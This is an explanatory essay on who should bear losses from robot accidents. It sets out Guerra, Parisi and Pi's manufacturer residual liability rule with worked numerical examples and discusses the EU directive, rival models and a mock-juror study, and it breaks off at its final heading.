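# Who should pay when a robot causes harm: the economic analysis of Guerra, Parisi and Pi

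## Who can prevent a robot accident, and what existing law leaves out

Tort law determines when the victim of an accident can make someone else pay for the loss. Its rules were developed for human mistakes, such as a driver speeding or a surgeon cutting in the wrong place. They fit less well when a machine's decision causes the harm, because the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on a machine. Alice Guerra, an economist at the University of Bologna, Francesco Parisi, of Bologna and the University of Minnesota's law school, and Daniel Pi, of the University of Maine's law school, asked who should bear the cost in such cases. They answered in two companion papers, published in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* online in November 2021 and in print in 2022. *Liability for robots I* (2021) reviews the legal problems. *Liability for robots II* (2021) builds an economic model and proposes that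 careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and that the manufacturer bears the rest. With Levi Seidel, they later merged the papers into a handbook chapter, *Robotic Torts* (2024).

In these papers, a robot is a machine whose decisions replace a person's, such as a self-driving car or software that trades shares. Guerra and colleagues consider only harm caused by those decisions. They leave aside a crash caused by a self-driving car's brakes failing, for example, because it would have happened with a person at the wheel too.

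### Care, activity and the residual loss

Economists judge a liability rule by what it leads people to do. The standard account comes from Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, who surveyed the field in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). He distinguishes the care level, which is how carefully someone acts each time (such as how fast a driver takes a corner), from the activity level, which is how often or how much they do it (such as how many miles they drive). Courts mostly use a negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if he took less than "due care", a standard set by the court. For some especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, they apply strict liability, under which the injurer pays for the harm he causes however careful he was.

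Strict liability and negligence can both lead an injurer to take the right amount of care. Let x be what he spends on care each time, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, which is smallest at some level of care x\*. Under strict liability, the injurer bears this whole cost, so he chooses x\* in his own interest. He also chooses x\* under a negligence rule that sets due care at that level, because he is liable for accidents if he spends less and gains nothing by spending more.

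Negligence and strict liability differ in their effect on the activity level. Suppose a careful drive to the shops costs the driver $1 in time and attention and still leaves pedestrians with an expected loss of $2. If the trip is worth $1.50 to him, it costs society $3 in total. Under negligence he goes anyway, because a careful driver owes nothing, but under strict liability he bears the whole $3 and stays at home. Shavell proved the general result in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that injurers under a negligence rule take due care but engage in the activity too much. His later survey extends the point to any precaution that a court cannot check, such as how often a driver glances in the rear-view mirror.

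Residual liability is the burden of bearing the loss when nobody was negligent. Under a plain negligence rule it falls on the victim. A pedestrian pays for her own broken leg, which gives her a reason to consider how far she walks beside busy roads. Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence (a careless victim recovers nothing) moves the burden to the driver, who then drives the right amount while pedestrians walk too much. Shavell showed that no liability rule that depends on care and harm can correct both how much people drive and how much they walk, because each party would have to bear the full loss. Adding a tax on driving could solve this, but using a liability rule alone means choosing whose unseen precautions, such as driving or walking less, matter more.

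Guerra and colleagues apply this reasoning to robots. The party who bears the residual loss wants to prevent accidents, while any other party only wants to be able to show due care.

### What each party controls

Their model has three parties. The operator uses the robot and keeps some control over it, if only by maintaining it or watching for its warnings. The victim is a third party, such as a pedestrian. The model treats everyone who develops, programs, produces and sells the robot as a single firm, the manufacturer. The main analysis excludes machines that run with no human role.

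| Party | What a court can check | What a court can hardly check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Maintenance, response to alerts, use within the robot's designed range | How much the operator uses the robot |
| Victim | Care taken near the robot | How often the victim comes near it |
| Manufacturer | Bugs and other malfunctions | Whether more research would have made the robot's decisions safer |

Most of the argument depends on the manufacturer's row. Guerra and colleagues treat research as a "durable precaution" because a safer algorithm has to be invented only once and then keeps preventing accidents however much people use the robot, with little risk that anyone will forget it. A driver, by contrast, has to check the mirror on every trip, so the effort grows with the miles driven. Guerra and colleagues also count safety updates after the sale as part of the same investment. The assumption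 of durability suits software that stays fixed between updates, but it seems weaker for a robot that keeps learning in use, because what it learns on the road may undo what its makers tested.

The robot itself, on their account, cannot be negligent. It executes an algorithm and has no care level to raise or lower. The chance of a machine error therefore depends on the quality of the algorithm, and that depends on what the manufacturer spent on research. (They leave to later work the idea that courts might compare a robot with a "reasonable robot".)

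A court could in principle find the manufacturer negligent for spending too little on research, but Guerra and colleagues doubt that this would work. The judge would have to know how much safety another million dollars would have bought, and only the manufacturer has direct information about that. Like a driver's glance in the mirror, research is therefore a precaution that negligence law does not cover. By Shavell's theorem, the manufacturer will do enough research only if it bears the residual loss.

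### Malfunctions and design limitations

Product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for some robot accidents. If a bug makes the robot behave in a way nobody intended, or the robot fails to carry out the decision its software reached, it has malfunctioned, and the victim can point to the defect. Guerra and colleagues worry more about what they call design limitations, where the software does what its makers wrote it to do but meets a circumstance they did not foresee. Their examples for self-driving cars include a stretch of road that is unusually slippery, which the car has no way of knowing, and a street that teenagers use for drag racing.

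The victim of such a crash cannot point to a bug. To win a defect claim, she would have to persuade a court that a sound design includes information about one stretch of one road. Guerra and colleagues think conventional law does not allow this, because failing to provide for every special circumstance is not a design flaw. The person using the car was not careless either, so the victim bears the loss. The manufacturer could have built cars that learn about slippery stretches and share the information with one another, but doing so would not reduce its liability.

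The drag-racing street is perhaps a better example than the slippery road. Many people would expect a car to cope with ice, and the more common a hazard is, the more a failure to handle it looks like an ordinary defect.

American law may also draw the line in a different place than Guerra and colleagues assume. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that this definition works for airbags but not for AI. A manufacturer intends an airbag to open on certain physical triggers, so if it does and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag hasn't malfunctioned. But developers tend to code AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash is then a departure from intent, and the developer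 is strictly liable however good the design was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and objects to it. If courts read the definition this way, the victim on the slippery road would have the claim that Guerra and colleagues thought she lacked, and the developer could reduce its liability by writing less ambitious safety goals.

### The law as it stood in 2021

Aircraft autopilots provide the longest record of how courts handle such machines. The first autopilot, a gyroscopic device that kept the wings level, dates from 1909. Guerra and colleagues found that airlines pay for autopilot accidents and manufacturers seldom do. A Californian court held an airline liable as early as 1968, in *Nelson v. American Airlines*. Manufacturers protected themselves with careful disclaimers and warnings, and they built up favourable precedents by fighting claims hard instead of settling.

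Product liability law has changed much since then, but the outcome has not. A claimant must show that the risk was reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult once the Federal Aviation Administration has approved the system. Pilots also have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it if it becomes unsafe, so the law treats the human who engaged it as responsible for what it does. In Shavell's terms, the airline bears the residual loss. It can train its crews and choose how much to fly, but it cannot rewrite the software. The regulator and the airlines presumably press manufacturers to do safety research, and the airlines, as expert customers, have far more leverage than a person who buys a household robot.

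Guerra and colleagues found very little settled law on self-driving cars. A 2016 US federal policy left liability to the states and listed factors for them to consider. By 2021 all fifty states had introduced bills on autonomous vehicles, mostly about whether the cars may use public roads. Tennessee's statute refers accidents to product liability law, common law or any other law that applies, so it doesn't settle who is liable.

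A case can be made for holding either the manufacturer or the driver of a self-driving car liable. The software is part of the car, and manufacturers already answer for defective cars. Plaintiffs recovered compensation, for example, in litigation over Toyotas that accelerated without any action by the driver. But drivers remained liable when cruise control and anti-lock brakes took over some of their tasks, and someone still decides whether to switch on the self-driving system. If there is neither negligence nor a defect, the victim goes uncompensated. European and Japanese rules of the time dealt with safety standards and which levels of automation were legal, but they too did not settle who should bear the losses.

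Surgical robots were in much the same position. Surgeons steer systems such as the da Vinci by hand, and patients have mostly sued over the surgeon's errors. Some have added a product claim against the manufacturer or a claim of vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the court held that the manufacturer must warn hospitals of the system's risks. These cases give courts no rule for a robot that itself mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour.

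Some scholars would fill the gap by making the robot a legal person, like a company. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic personhood" for autonomous robots in 2017, but in the United States the idea had never reached a legislature. Supporters want a registered entity with minimum capital, and perhaps insurance, so that victims know whom to sue. Guerra and colleagues are cautious because concepts such as good faith and wilfulness do not fit a robot, and liability does not deter something that has no wealth or freedom to lose.

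They do think a pool of assets deserves study, with or without personhood. The law could require a bond for robots that are likely to hurt third parties, or divert a small share of a robot's earnings into a fund, with the manufacturer or operator paying any claims beyond the fund. They also raise a more ambitious version, in which investors own robots as they own companies and capital moves towards the safer ones. A pool would help to pay victims. Whether it also prevented accidents would depend on who had to refill it, which is again the question of who should bear the residual loss.

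### The revised European directive

The European Union has since replaced its 1985 product liability directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to govern earlier ones. Software now counts as a product. According to the preamble to the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not for pure economic loss.

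A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But courts will now presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and she can establish that difficulty without explaining the AI system's particular characteristics. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it cannot reduce what it owes her on the grounds that a third party, such as an operator, contributed to the harm.

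Under the European Union directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding in the way the articles are.

Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that liability here depends on the manufacturer's continuing control, since a firm that can still send updates can still correct what the product has learned. He would apply the learning criterion only to systems that change after deployment. He calls these "generative", which is a loose label because many generative models stay fixed in use. He also finds the directive's ten-year limit on claims awkward for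 products that keep changing. The ten-year period restarts after a substantial modification, and under the preamble continuous learning can count as one.

The victim on the slippery road is more likely to win under these rules than under the law as it stood in 2021, but she could still lose. The preamble supports her claim if the car had learned a dangerous habit. If it had learned nothing, she must convince a court that the public is entitled to expect a car to handle a slippery road. She cannot prove her case just by showing that a better car came out the following year.

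The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence, within limits. Where it remains, the victim bears the residual loss from the least foreseeable accidents, and liability gives the manufacturer little reason to pay for research that would extend this knowledge. Such research could even make the manufacturer liable, since the defence no longer covers a defect once someone has worked out how to find it.

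## Placing the loss: the manufacturer residual liability rule

Guerra and colleagues call their proposal manufacturer residual liability, or MRL. The manufacturer pays for every accident that the robot's decisions cause, even if the robot has no defect, unless the operator or the victim was negligent. An operator is negligent if, for example, he uses a surgical robot on the wrong patient, sends a robotic ship out in prohibitive weather or alters the software. Under MRL, the victim on the slippery road would not have to argue about what counts as a defect. If she had been careful, she would recover damages from the operator if he was negligent and otherwise from the manufacturer.

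The rule has three versions because it can be added to any of the three common negligence rules. This table shows who bears the loss under each version.

| Operator | Victim | Simple negligence | Contributory negligence | Comparative negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Negligent | Careful | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Careful | Negligent | Victim | Victim | Victim |
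| Negligent | Negligent | Operator | Victim | Operator and victim, in proportion to fault |

The versions differ only when both the operator and the victim are negligent. Simple negligence is the easiest to administer because the court looks only at the operator, and it suits accidents that victims can do little to prevent. Contributory negligence bars a careless victim from recovering anything, even if the operator was far more careless. For that reason, several American states have replaced it with comparative negligence, which most civil law countries also use.

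If a robot is so autonomous that its operator has no control over it, the operator's care no longer matters. MRL then becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence when the victim was careless. If the victim uses a fully autonomous robot too, as in a world with only self-driving cars, that defence also disappears.

No legal system uses MRL, so the case for it is theoretical. It depends on a model of what the three parties would do.

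### The social optimum

Guerra and colleagues start from what the activities are worth to society after accidents and precautions:

V_O(w) + V_V(z) − (wz/r)p(x,y)L − wx − zy − r

The operator uses the robot w times, spends x on care each time, and gets a total value of V_O(w) from using it. The victim engages in an activity, such as walking near the road, at level z and with care y, and gets a value of V_V(z) from it. An accident causes a loss L. The likelihood of an accident, p(x,y), falls as either party takes more care. The manufacturer spends r on the robot, including research and later safety updates.

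The third term is the expected accident loss. It contains w times z because an accident can happen only when a robot is in use and a victim is nearby. Making the loss proportional to use seems reasonable, at least for cars. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) cites American traffic statistics according to which someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

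Research, r, appears in the formula as a cost with no multiplier, because the manufacturer pays for it once no matter how much people use the robot. It also divides the expected loss, so doubling r halves that loss. Human care therefore becomes less valuable as the robot gets safer, which fits the assumption that automation replaces human precautions. Dividing by r keeps the formula simple, and Guerra and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold for more general loss functions.

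The optimum has five conditions, one for each choice that the parties make:

- **Care (x and y):** the last dollar that the operator spends on care reduces expected losses by one dollar, and the same is true of the victim.
- **Activity (w and z):** the operator's last use of the robot is worth exactly what it costs, counting both his care and the extra accident risk, so V_O′(w) = (z/r)pL + x. The victim's condition is V_V′(z) = (w/r)pL + y.
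- **Research (r):** the last dollar of research also reduces expected losses by one dollar, so (wz/r²)pL = 1.

The following example applies the papers' equations to illustrative numbers, since Guerra and colleagues give none. Suppose the victim is always present (z = 1), can do nothing to avoid an accident, and gets no benefit of her own. An accident costs $800, and p = 1/x, so the chance of an accident in each use is 1/(rx). The operator's value is V_O = 12w − 0.04w², so the first use is worth about $12 and each further use is worth 8 cents less than the one before.

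The optimum is then $2 of care per use, 100 uses and $200 of research. The operator gets $800 of value, and subtracting $200 for care, $200 for research and $200 of expected loss leaves society with a surplus of $200. Research equals the expected loss because the formula divides the loss by r, so if (wz/r²)pL is 1, then (wz/r)pL must be r. A different loss function would generally give a different ratio of research to expected loss.

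### Care and research under the rule

In the first result (Proposition 3.1), MRL gives operators and victims the right incentives to take care and the manufacturer the right incentive to do research.

Operators and victims still take care under this rule because the manufacturer pays only if both of them were careful. In the example, a careful operator spends $2 per use on care and owes nothing. If he cut that to $1, he would save $1 but face $4 of expected damages. The victim has a similar incentive, because she loses her compensation if she is careless while the operator is careful.

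Even if each party expects to pay only part of the loss, they cannot both be careless without at least one wanting to change, however the court splits the loss. Suppose both were careless and neither wanted to change. Each would then be paying no more, in care plus a share of the loss, than due care alone would cost. Added together, the whole loss and both parties' care would cost no more than due care by both. But due care minimises the total cost of care and losses, and that total includes some accident losses even when everyone is careful. The total must therefore always be more than the cost of due care alone, which contradicts the supposition. Guerra and colleagues treat the care result as well known and leave out the proof.

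Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, makes the stronger claim that due care is a dominant strategy for both parties, meaning it is best for each whatever the other does. This seems too strong for some versions of the rule. Under contributory negligence, an operator who faces a careless victim owes nothing, so he would gain by being careless too. The result requires only that each party takes care when the other does.

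Since operators and victims are careful, the manufacturer expects to pay for all the remaining accidents. It chooses its research spending r to minimise r + (wz/r)pL, the sum of that spending and its expected liability. These are the only parts of the social formula that depend on r, so the manufacturer chooses the socially optimal amount of research, given how much people use the robot, without a court having to decide how much is enough.

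Under negligence alone the manufacturer has no such reason to spend. In the model it would spend nothing and the expected loss would be infinite, so the example assumes that regulators or customers insist on at least $50 of research. A robot this unsafe needs $4 of care per use, and if courts require that much, operators will provide it. They still use the robot 100 times, because they don't pay for the accidents. The expected loss is now $400, all of it falling on victims, and the surplus is −$50, so society would be better off without the robot. A different minimum would change the surplus, but the manufacturer would still have no reason to spend more than required.

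### Why safer robots can be cheaper

One might expect safer robots to cost more and buyers to refuse to pay the difference. A careful operator owes nothing under MRL, so he gains little from a lower accident risk itself. He also usually can't judge a robot's safety when he buys it, because design limitations show up in use.

Under manufacturer residual liability (MRL), a manufacturer has to cover its expected liability as well as its research, and a more dangerous robot brings more liability. If operators use the robot 100 times with $2 of care, a manufacturer that spends $100 on research expects to pay $400 in damages, for a total of $500. If it spends $200 on research, it expects to pay $200 in damages, for a total of $400. Competition on price then favours the safer robot, even if buyers know nothing about safety and don't care about it. Guerra and colleagues conclude that in a competitive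 market the cheapest robots will be optimally safe (Corollary 3.2).

Guerra, Parisi and Pi also say that safer robots will be less expensive, but this is true only up to the optimal level of research spending. A manufacturer that spent $400 on research would cut its expected damages to $100, but its total cost would be back at $500.

Their formula for the price is also doubtful. They give the competitive price as the marginal cost, wzpL/r², and point out that it falls as r rises. But this expression is the liability that one more dollar of research would save, and their condition for optimal research sets it equal to 1. Every optimally safe robot would then sell for $1, whatever its use. This does not undermine Corollary 3.2, because the argument from total cost does not need the formula.

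Operators who already own a robot must also decide when to replace it. A safer robot needs less human care. Replacing the $50 robot with the $200 one reduces due care from $4 to $2 per use, which saves $200 over 100 uses but only $20 over ten. Heavy users therefore upgrade first, and the newest robots go where they prevent the most accidents (Corollary 3.3). This depends on courts requiring less care from people who use safer robots. If the legal standard of care stayed at $4, the operator would save nothing by upgrading.

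People who use their robots lightly may keep old ones for a long time. The manufacturer is liable for these too, so it has a reason to offer free upgrades, set expiry dates or lease robots instead of selling them. A manufacturer that has gone out of business cannot do this, so Guerra and colleagues suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or requiring periodic inspections.

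### Overuse and the second best

Under MRL, careful operators and victims bear none of the accident losses, so both do too much of whatever exposes people to the robot, unless prices discourage them (Proposition 3.4). This result extends Shavell's theorem by adding a third party.

In the example, the operator keeps using the robot until the last use is worth only the $2 he spends on care, so he uses it 125 times instead of 100. The manufacturer responds to the extra risk by raising its research spending to about $224, and the surplus falls from $200 to about $178. That is still far better than the −$50 under negligence alone.

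In theory, a court could prevent overuse by setting a standard for how much people drive as well as how carefully. But Carbonara and colleagues point out that even a court that knew how much someone drove could not easily determine the right amount, because it would not know what the trips were worth to the driver.

Economists call an outcome "second-best" when it is the best available under a constraint of this kind. In *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties*, Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi (2014) distinguish second-best from first-best rules in accident law. A first-best rule would set both care and activity levels, but real courts can set only the standard of care and decide who bears the remaining loss. The party who bears it chooses the right activity level given what the other party does. Because the other party is doing too much, this choice usually differs from the ideal one.

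The same qualification applies to "optimal" research and care under MRL. The manufacturer spends $224 on research, which is the right amount for 125 uses, but the optimal number of uses is 100. That research makes the robot safe enough to need only about $1.89 of care per use, so the $2 that is right at the optimum is slightly too much. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this effect on care in a footnote and describe their results as second-best for that reason.

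Guerra, Parisi and Pi also write that residual liability can fall on only one party. Parisi's earlier work with Dari-Mattiacci and others suggests otherwise. They studied rules that split the loss between an injurer and a victim who were both careful, and found that under certain conditions a split does not weaken the incentive to take care. The split also gives each party part of the incentive to limit its activity.

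In the example, if the operator bore a quarter of the residual loss and the manufacturer bore the rest, the operator would use the robot about 118 times and the surplus would rise from $178 to about $184. The manufacturer would spend less on research, but society would lose little because the last few dollars of that spending bought safety worth hardly more than they cost. The gain from splitting the loss is small, and a usage fee can produce a larger one.

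### The usage fee

The manufacturer can pass its liability on to operators through its prices, a process Guerra and colleagues call percolation. Robots can record their use, such as a car's miles or a surgical robot's operations, so the manufacturer can charge a fee for each use equal to the liability that use creates, τ = (z/r)pL. The operator then weighs the benefit of each use against the fee plus the cost of his care, which is the condition for the optimum (Corollary 3.5).

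In the example, the fee is $2. The operator stops when another use is worth less than $4, so he uses the robot 100 times, and the manufacturer spends $200 on research. The surplus returns to $200.

| Rule | Care per use | Uses | Research | Expected loss | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | $2 | 100 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Negligence alone, with a $50 research floor | $4 | 100 | $50 | $400 | −$50 |
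| MRL without a fee | $2 | 125 | $224 | $224 | $178 |
| MRL with a $2 fee | $2 | 100 | $200 | $200 | $200 |

Guerra and colleagues argue that a manufacturer that can pass on its liability still has a reason to make safe robots, because a safer robot carries a lower fee and so will attract customers. The $50 robot would need a fee of $4 per use, and its operators would also have to spend $4 on care. This argument depends on the manufacturer having competitors.

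The possibility of a fee is also a reason to make the manufacturer liable. If operators bore the residual loss, they would have to push manufacturers towards safer designs by paying more for them, or by demanding that manufacturers insure operators against poor quality. Guerra and colleagues think this would work less well, because a manufacturer can measure use much more easily than an operator can measure the quality of software.

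Parisi extends the rule to other third parties who control a risk, such as toll road companies, which could charge by the mile, and swimming pool owners, who could charge by the hour. If a limousine firm uses the toll road, its fares rise to cover the toll and its passengers travel less. Victims who buy nothing from anyone are harder to influence this way. A pedestrian pays no fee to the maker of a self-driving car, and if she is careful she expects compensation for any injury, so she has no financial reason to avoid busy roads. This problem doesn't appear in the example because the victim there has no choices to make.

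This is the other reason Guerra and colleagues call MRL second-best, and a fee does not remove it. They accept that some choice always remains uncontrolled, and judge that the victim's activity matters less than the manufacturer's research or the operator's use of the robot. They offer no data for this judgement, and say a different rule might be better where victims' activity is the main source of risk. The judgement seems plausible for pedestrians, who can hardly stop walking, though the model leaves out people's non-financial reasons for fearing injury.

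### Paying for the research

The usage fee does not cover all of the manufacturer's costs. In the example, 100 uses at $2 bring in $200, which pays for the expected liability and leaves nothing for the $200 of research. Without another source of income, the manufacturer would lose $200, so it would not make the robot.

An upfront price of $200 solves this. The operator pays it once, so it does not affect how often he uses the robot, and he is still $200 better off than without it. A single upfront price covering everything would be about $447, because he would use the robot 125 times, and would leave him only $178 better off. A manufacturer that charged both an upfront price and a usage fee could therefore win customers from one that charged only an upfront price. This supports the view of Guerra and colleagues that competitive manufacturers would introduce the fee without a law requiring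 it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same difference between the two kinds of price in a model where one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. A fee per token (a small unit of text) makes each extra unit of output more expensive, so firms produce less and use the AI less. The flat part of a subscription does not change how much they produce. In Tsoy's main model, the firms bear the cost of accidents rather than the provider, but he reports that an extension with a liable provider works similarly. So a liable provider that recovered the damages it paid through flat subscriptions would raise its customers' bills without giving them a reason to limit risky use.

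Charging only by use creates the opposite problem. In the example, the usage fee would have to be at least about $5.12 to cover both liability and research. At that price the operator uses the robot only 61 times, and the surplus falls to about $149, less than with no usage fee. The distortion would be smaller in a larger market, where the manufacturer could spread the cost of its research over more uses.

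## Checking the assumptions: markets, proof and rival rules

### A manufacturer without competitors

Competition keeps the usage fee in the example down to $2, the liability that each use creates. A monopolist that could charge only by use would make the most money with a fee of about $6.50, and the operator would then use the robot about 44 times instead of 100. The monopolist would still spend the right amount on research for 44 uses (about $132), because it pays for the accidents, but the surplus would fall from $200 to about $96. If it could also charge an upfront price, it would make the most by charging $400 for the robot and $2 per use. The surplus would return to $200, and the monopolist would keep all of it.

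Real buyers differ in how much they value a robot, so a monopolist can seldom charge each the ideal price. Langlais and Li (2024) modelled such a market in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*. Their monopolist sells a robot that runs by itself in some conditions and hands control to its user in others. The manufacturer can reduce harm in the autonomous mode by maintaining the software, and the user can reduce it in the human-driven mode by taking care. Research widens the range of conditions the robot can handle alone. Langlais and Li compared four legal regimes, which pair strict liability or negligence for the manufacturer with strict liability or negligence for the user.

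Manufacturers and users take the right amount of care under all four regimes, but research and sales are generally wrong:

- **Liability of the manufacturer:** strict liability leads to less research and fewer sales than negligence does.
- **Liability of the user:** strict liability reduces research and sales when the market is small and increases them when it is large.
- **Comparison with the optimum:** the monopolist may do too little or too much. If users are strictly liable and the manufacturer pays only for negligence, for instance, it can sell too many robots and overspend on research.

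No liability regime is best in every case. A monopolist reaches the optimum if both sides face strict liability, a regulator fixes the number of robots, and the monopolist may charge each buyer the most he would pay.

The finding that strict liability reduces research seems to contradict Guerra and colleagues, who want the manufacturer to be liable so that it does more research. But the two models assume that research has different effects. In the MRL model, research makes the robot's decisions safer and so reduces the manufacturer's liability. In Langlais and Li's model, research makes the robot run by itself more often, and the manufacturer is liable only when it does. Real research presumably has both effects. Langlais and Li also assume that courts can check all the relevant precautions, whereas the case for MRL assumes that courts cannot check research.

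None of the four regimes is manufacturer residual liability (MRL), although negligence for users combined with strict liability for the manufacturer comes close. Guerra and colleagues leave imperfect markets to later work.

### Proving that the operator was careless

Under MRL, a careful victim has little reason to investigate the operator, because the manufacturer must pay her unless someone proves the operator negligent. Guerra and colleagues expect the manufacturer to investigate instead, and to do it better. A patient can hardly find out what a surgeon did wrong with a robot during a complex operation, but the manufacturer can make the robot log its decisions. It can also put a black box or dashcam in a car. The manufacturer has good reason to collect this evidence, since proof of the operator's negligence frees it from paying. Operators who know about the log also have more reason to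 take care.

The drawback is that the manufacturer gains whenever a court blames the operator, rightly or wrongly, and has some influence over what counts as negligence. Guerra and colleagues' examples of negligence include ignoring the robot's alerts and using it outside its designed range, but the manufacturer writes the alerts and defines the range. A carmaker could tell drivers to watch the road at every moment, knowing that few will do so while the car drives itself. It could also choose what the car's log records, how long to keep it, and how easily a driver's lawyer can read it.

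If courts wrongly blamed operators for accidents, manufacturers would have less incentive to do research. Suppose courts did this in half of the accidents in the example, and the operator still used the robot 100 times with $2 of care. The manufacturer would cut its research spending from $200 to about $141, and the expected loss would rise from $200 to about $283.

Courts could limit this problem by asking what a sensible operator would have done, regardless of the manual's instructions. Lawmakers could also specify what a robot must record, and require courts to presume that the operator was careful if the manufacturer does not produce the log. The European Union's directive already requires courts to presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

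Parisi suggests that the law might instead presume that injurers and victims were negligent when the party bearing the residual loss has no advantage in gathering evidence. This would be harsh on an operator whose best evidence is in the manufacturer's log, but the manufacturer has the advantage in that case, so Parisi's reason for the presumption would not apply.

### How mock jurors move the blame

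Juries might blame operators too readily even if manufacturers did nothing to encourage it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to hold the nearest human responsible when an automated system fails. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar tendency in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors.

Each participant judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the loss of a business's data. In the first of three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company supplying it. (The study calls this company the deployer, but its role is closer to the manufacturer's in MRL.) In the second phase, they divided the fault again after learning that an AI system is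 not a legal person and cannot be at fault. In the third, they answered once more after learning how the law converts shares of fault into money.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI itself in at least one of their two cases. Three of them began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript but reacted differently when they could no longer blame the AI:

| | Victim | User | AI company | AI system |
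|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. By that benchmark, blame shifted to the user or the victim in 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. The second participant scaled up the other shares in proportion, and by that benchmark the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, because someone who scales up the shares in proportion has not changed how much she blames the company relative to the user.

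Even a small shift of blame towards the user could matter a great deal under MRL. When jurors can divide fault, for example 40% to the company and 35% to the user, the company usually pays something. But under MRL, the company pays nothing if jurors find the user negligent, unless the victim can also prove a defect.

Participants rarely adjusted their findings to help the victim once they knew the financial consequences. Some learned of rules with a threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgements then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule. One participant lowered the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover damages.

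The experiment can't show how often real juries would shift blame this way. Participants read short descriptions on their own, with no lawyers, witnesses or deliberation, and a real jury is never invited to blame the AI. Every participant went through the change of rules, so some may have shifted blame only because they had second thoughts. The user was partly at fault in all four cases, so the experiment doesn't test whether jurors would recognise a careful operator. Under MRL, they would have to do that before the manufacturer had to pay.

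### Operators and manufacturers who cannot pay

Guerra and colleagues say that the efficiency of MRL does not depend on the operator's wealth, because the manufacturer pays when the operator was careful. But the operator takes care only because he would otherwise owe damages, and that threat is weak if he has little to lose. In the example, cutting his spending on care from $2 to $1 per use exposes him to $4 of expected damages. If he could pay only $100 of an $800 loss, his expected damages would be 50 cents, less than the $1 he saves by being careless. The victim would then recover at most $100, since the manufacturer owes nothing when the operator is negligent.

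Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier described another remedy in a 2005 paper. They called it "residual-manufacturer liability", a similar name for a different rule, under which the maker of a dangerous product such as a gun pays whatever an insolvent user cannot. Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability when an AI company and a user were both negligent, so that the victim could collect the full award from either. This would not help when only the user was negligent. Hay and Spier's rule would cover that case, but the manufacturer would then pay for carelessness it may be unable to prevent.

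If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the residual loss falls on the victim. Treating the use of its obsolete robots as negligence has some basis in existing law. Guerra and colleagues cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, for the duty to keep equipment up to date. But an operator who doesn't know how old his robot is won't respond to the threat of liability, so they also propose inspections.

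These measures do not compensate anyone an old robot has already injured. They also come too late to influence a young firm that expects to fail before most claims arrive and so has less reason to do research. The bond or fund that Guerra and colleagues discuss in their first paper would address both problems if firms had to pay into it early enough.

### Strangers and fully autonomous robots

MRL does not discourage strangers from spending time near robots. Guerra and colleagues suggest in a footnote that technology might reduce this problem. A manufacturer that wants to prove victims' negligence may fit its robots with sensors that record what people nearby do, and courts could then judge precautions they previously could not observe. Sensors would be better at recording whether a pedestrian looks before crossing than how many walks she takes, and they would also record many people who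 are never in an accident.

Under MRL, the manufacturer becomes strictly liable once a robot is fully autonomous, so it matters where the law draws that line. Guerra and colleagues note that autonomy comes in degrees but treat its legal effect as binary, depending on whether a human had a role in the task. That could give manufacturers a reason to keep a nominal human role, because they can avoid paying by showing that the operator neglected even a minor duty to monitor the robot.

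The best rule may also change as robots spread. In *Tort Law for Robots*, Guerra and Pi (2015) made the efficient rule depend on the technology's stage of development. They found that during the "adoption phase", when only part of the market has switched to the automated technology, a tailored negligence standard produces the right amount of care but does nothing new to control activity levels. The later papers propose the usage fee to address activity levels. Langlais and Li's results also vary with the size of the market.

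### Damages paid to the state

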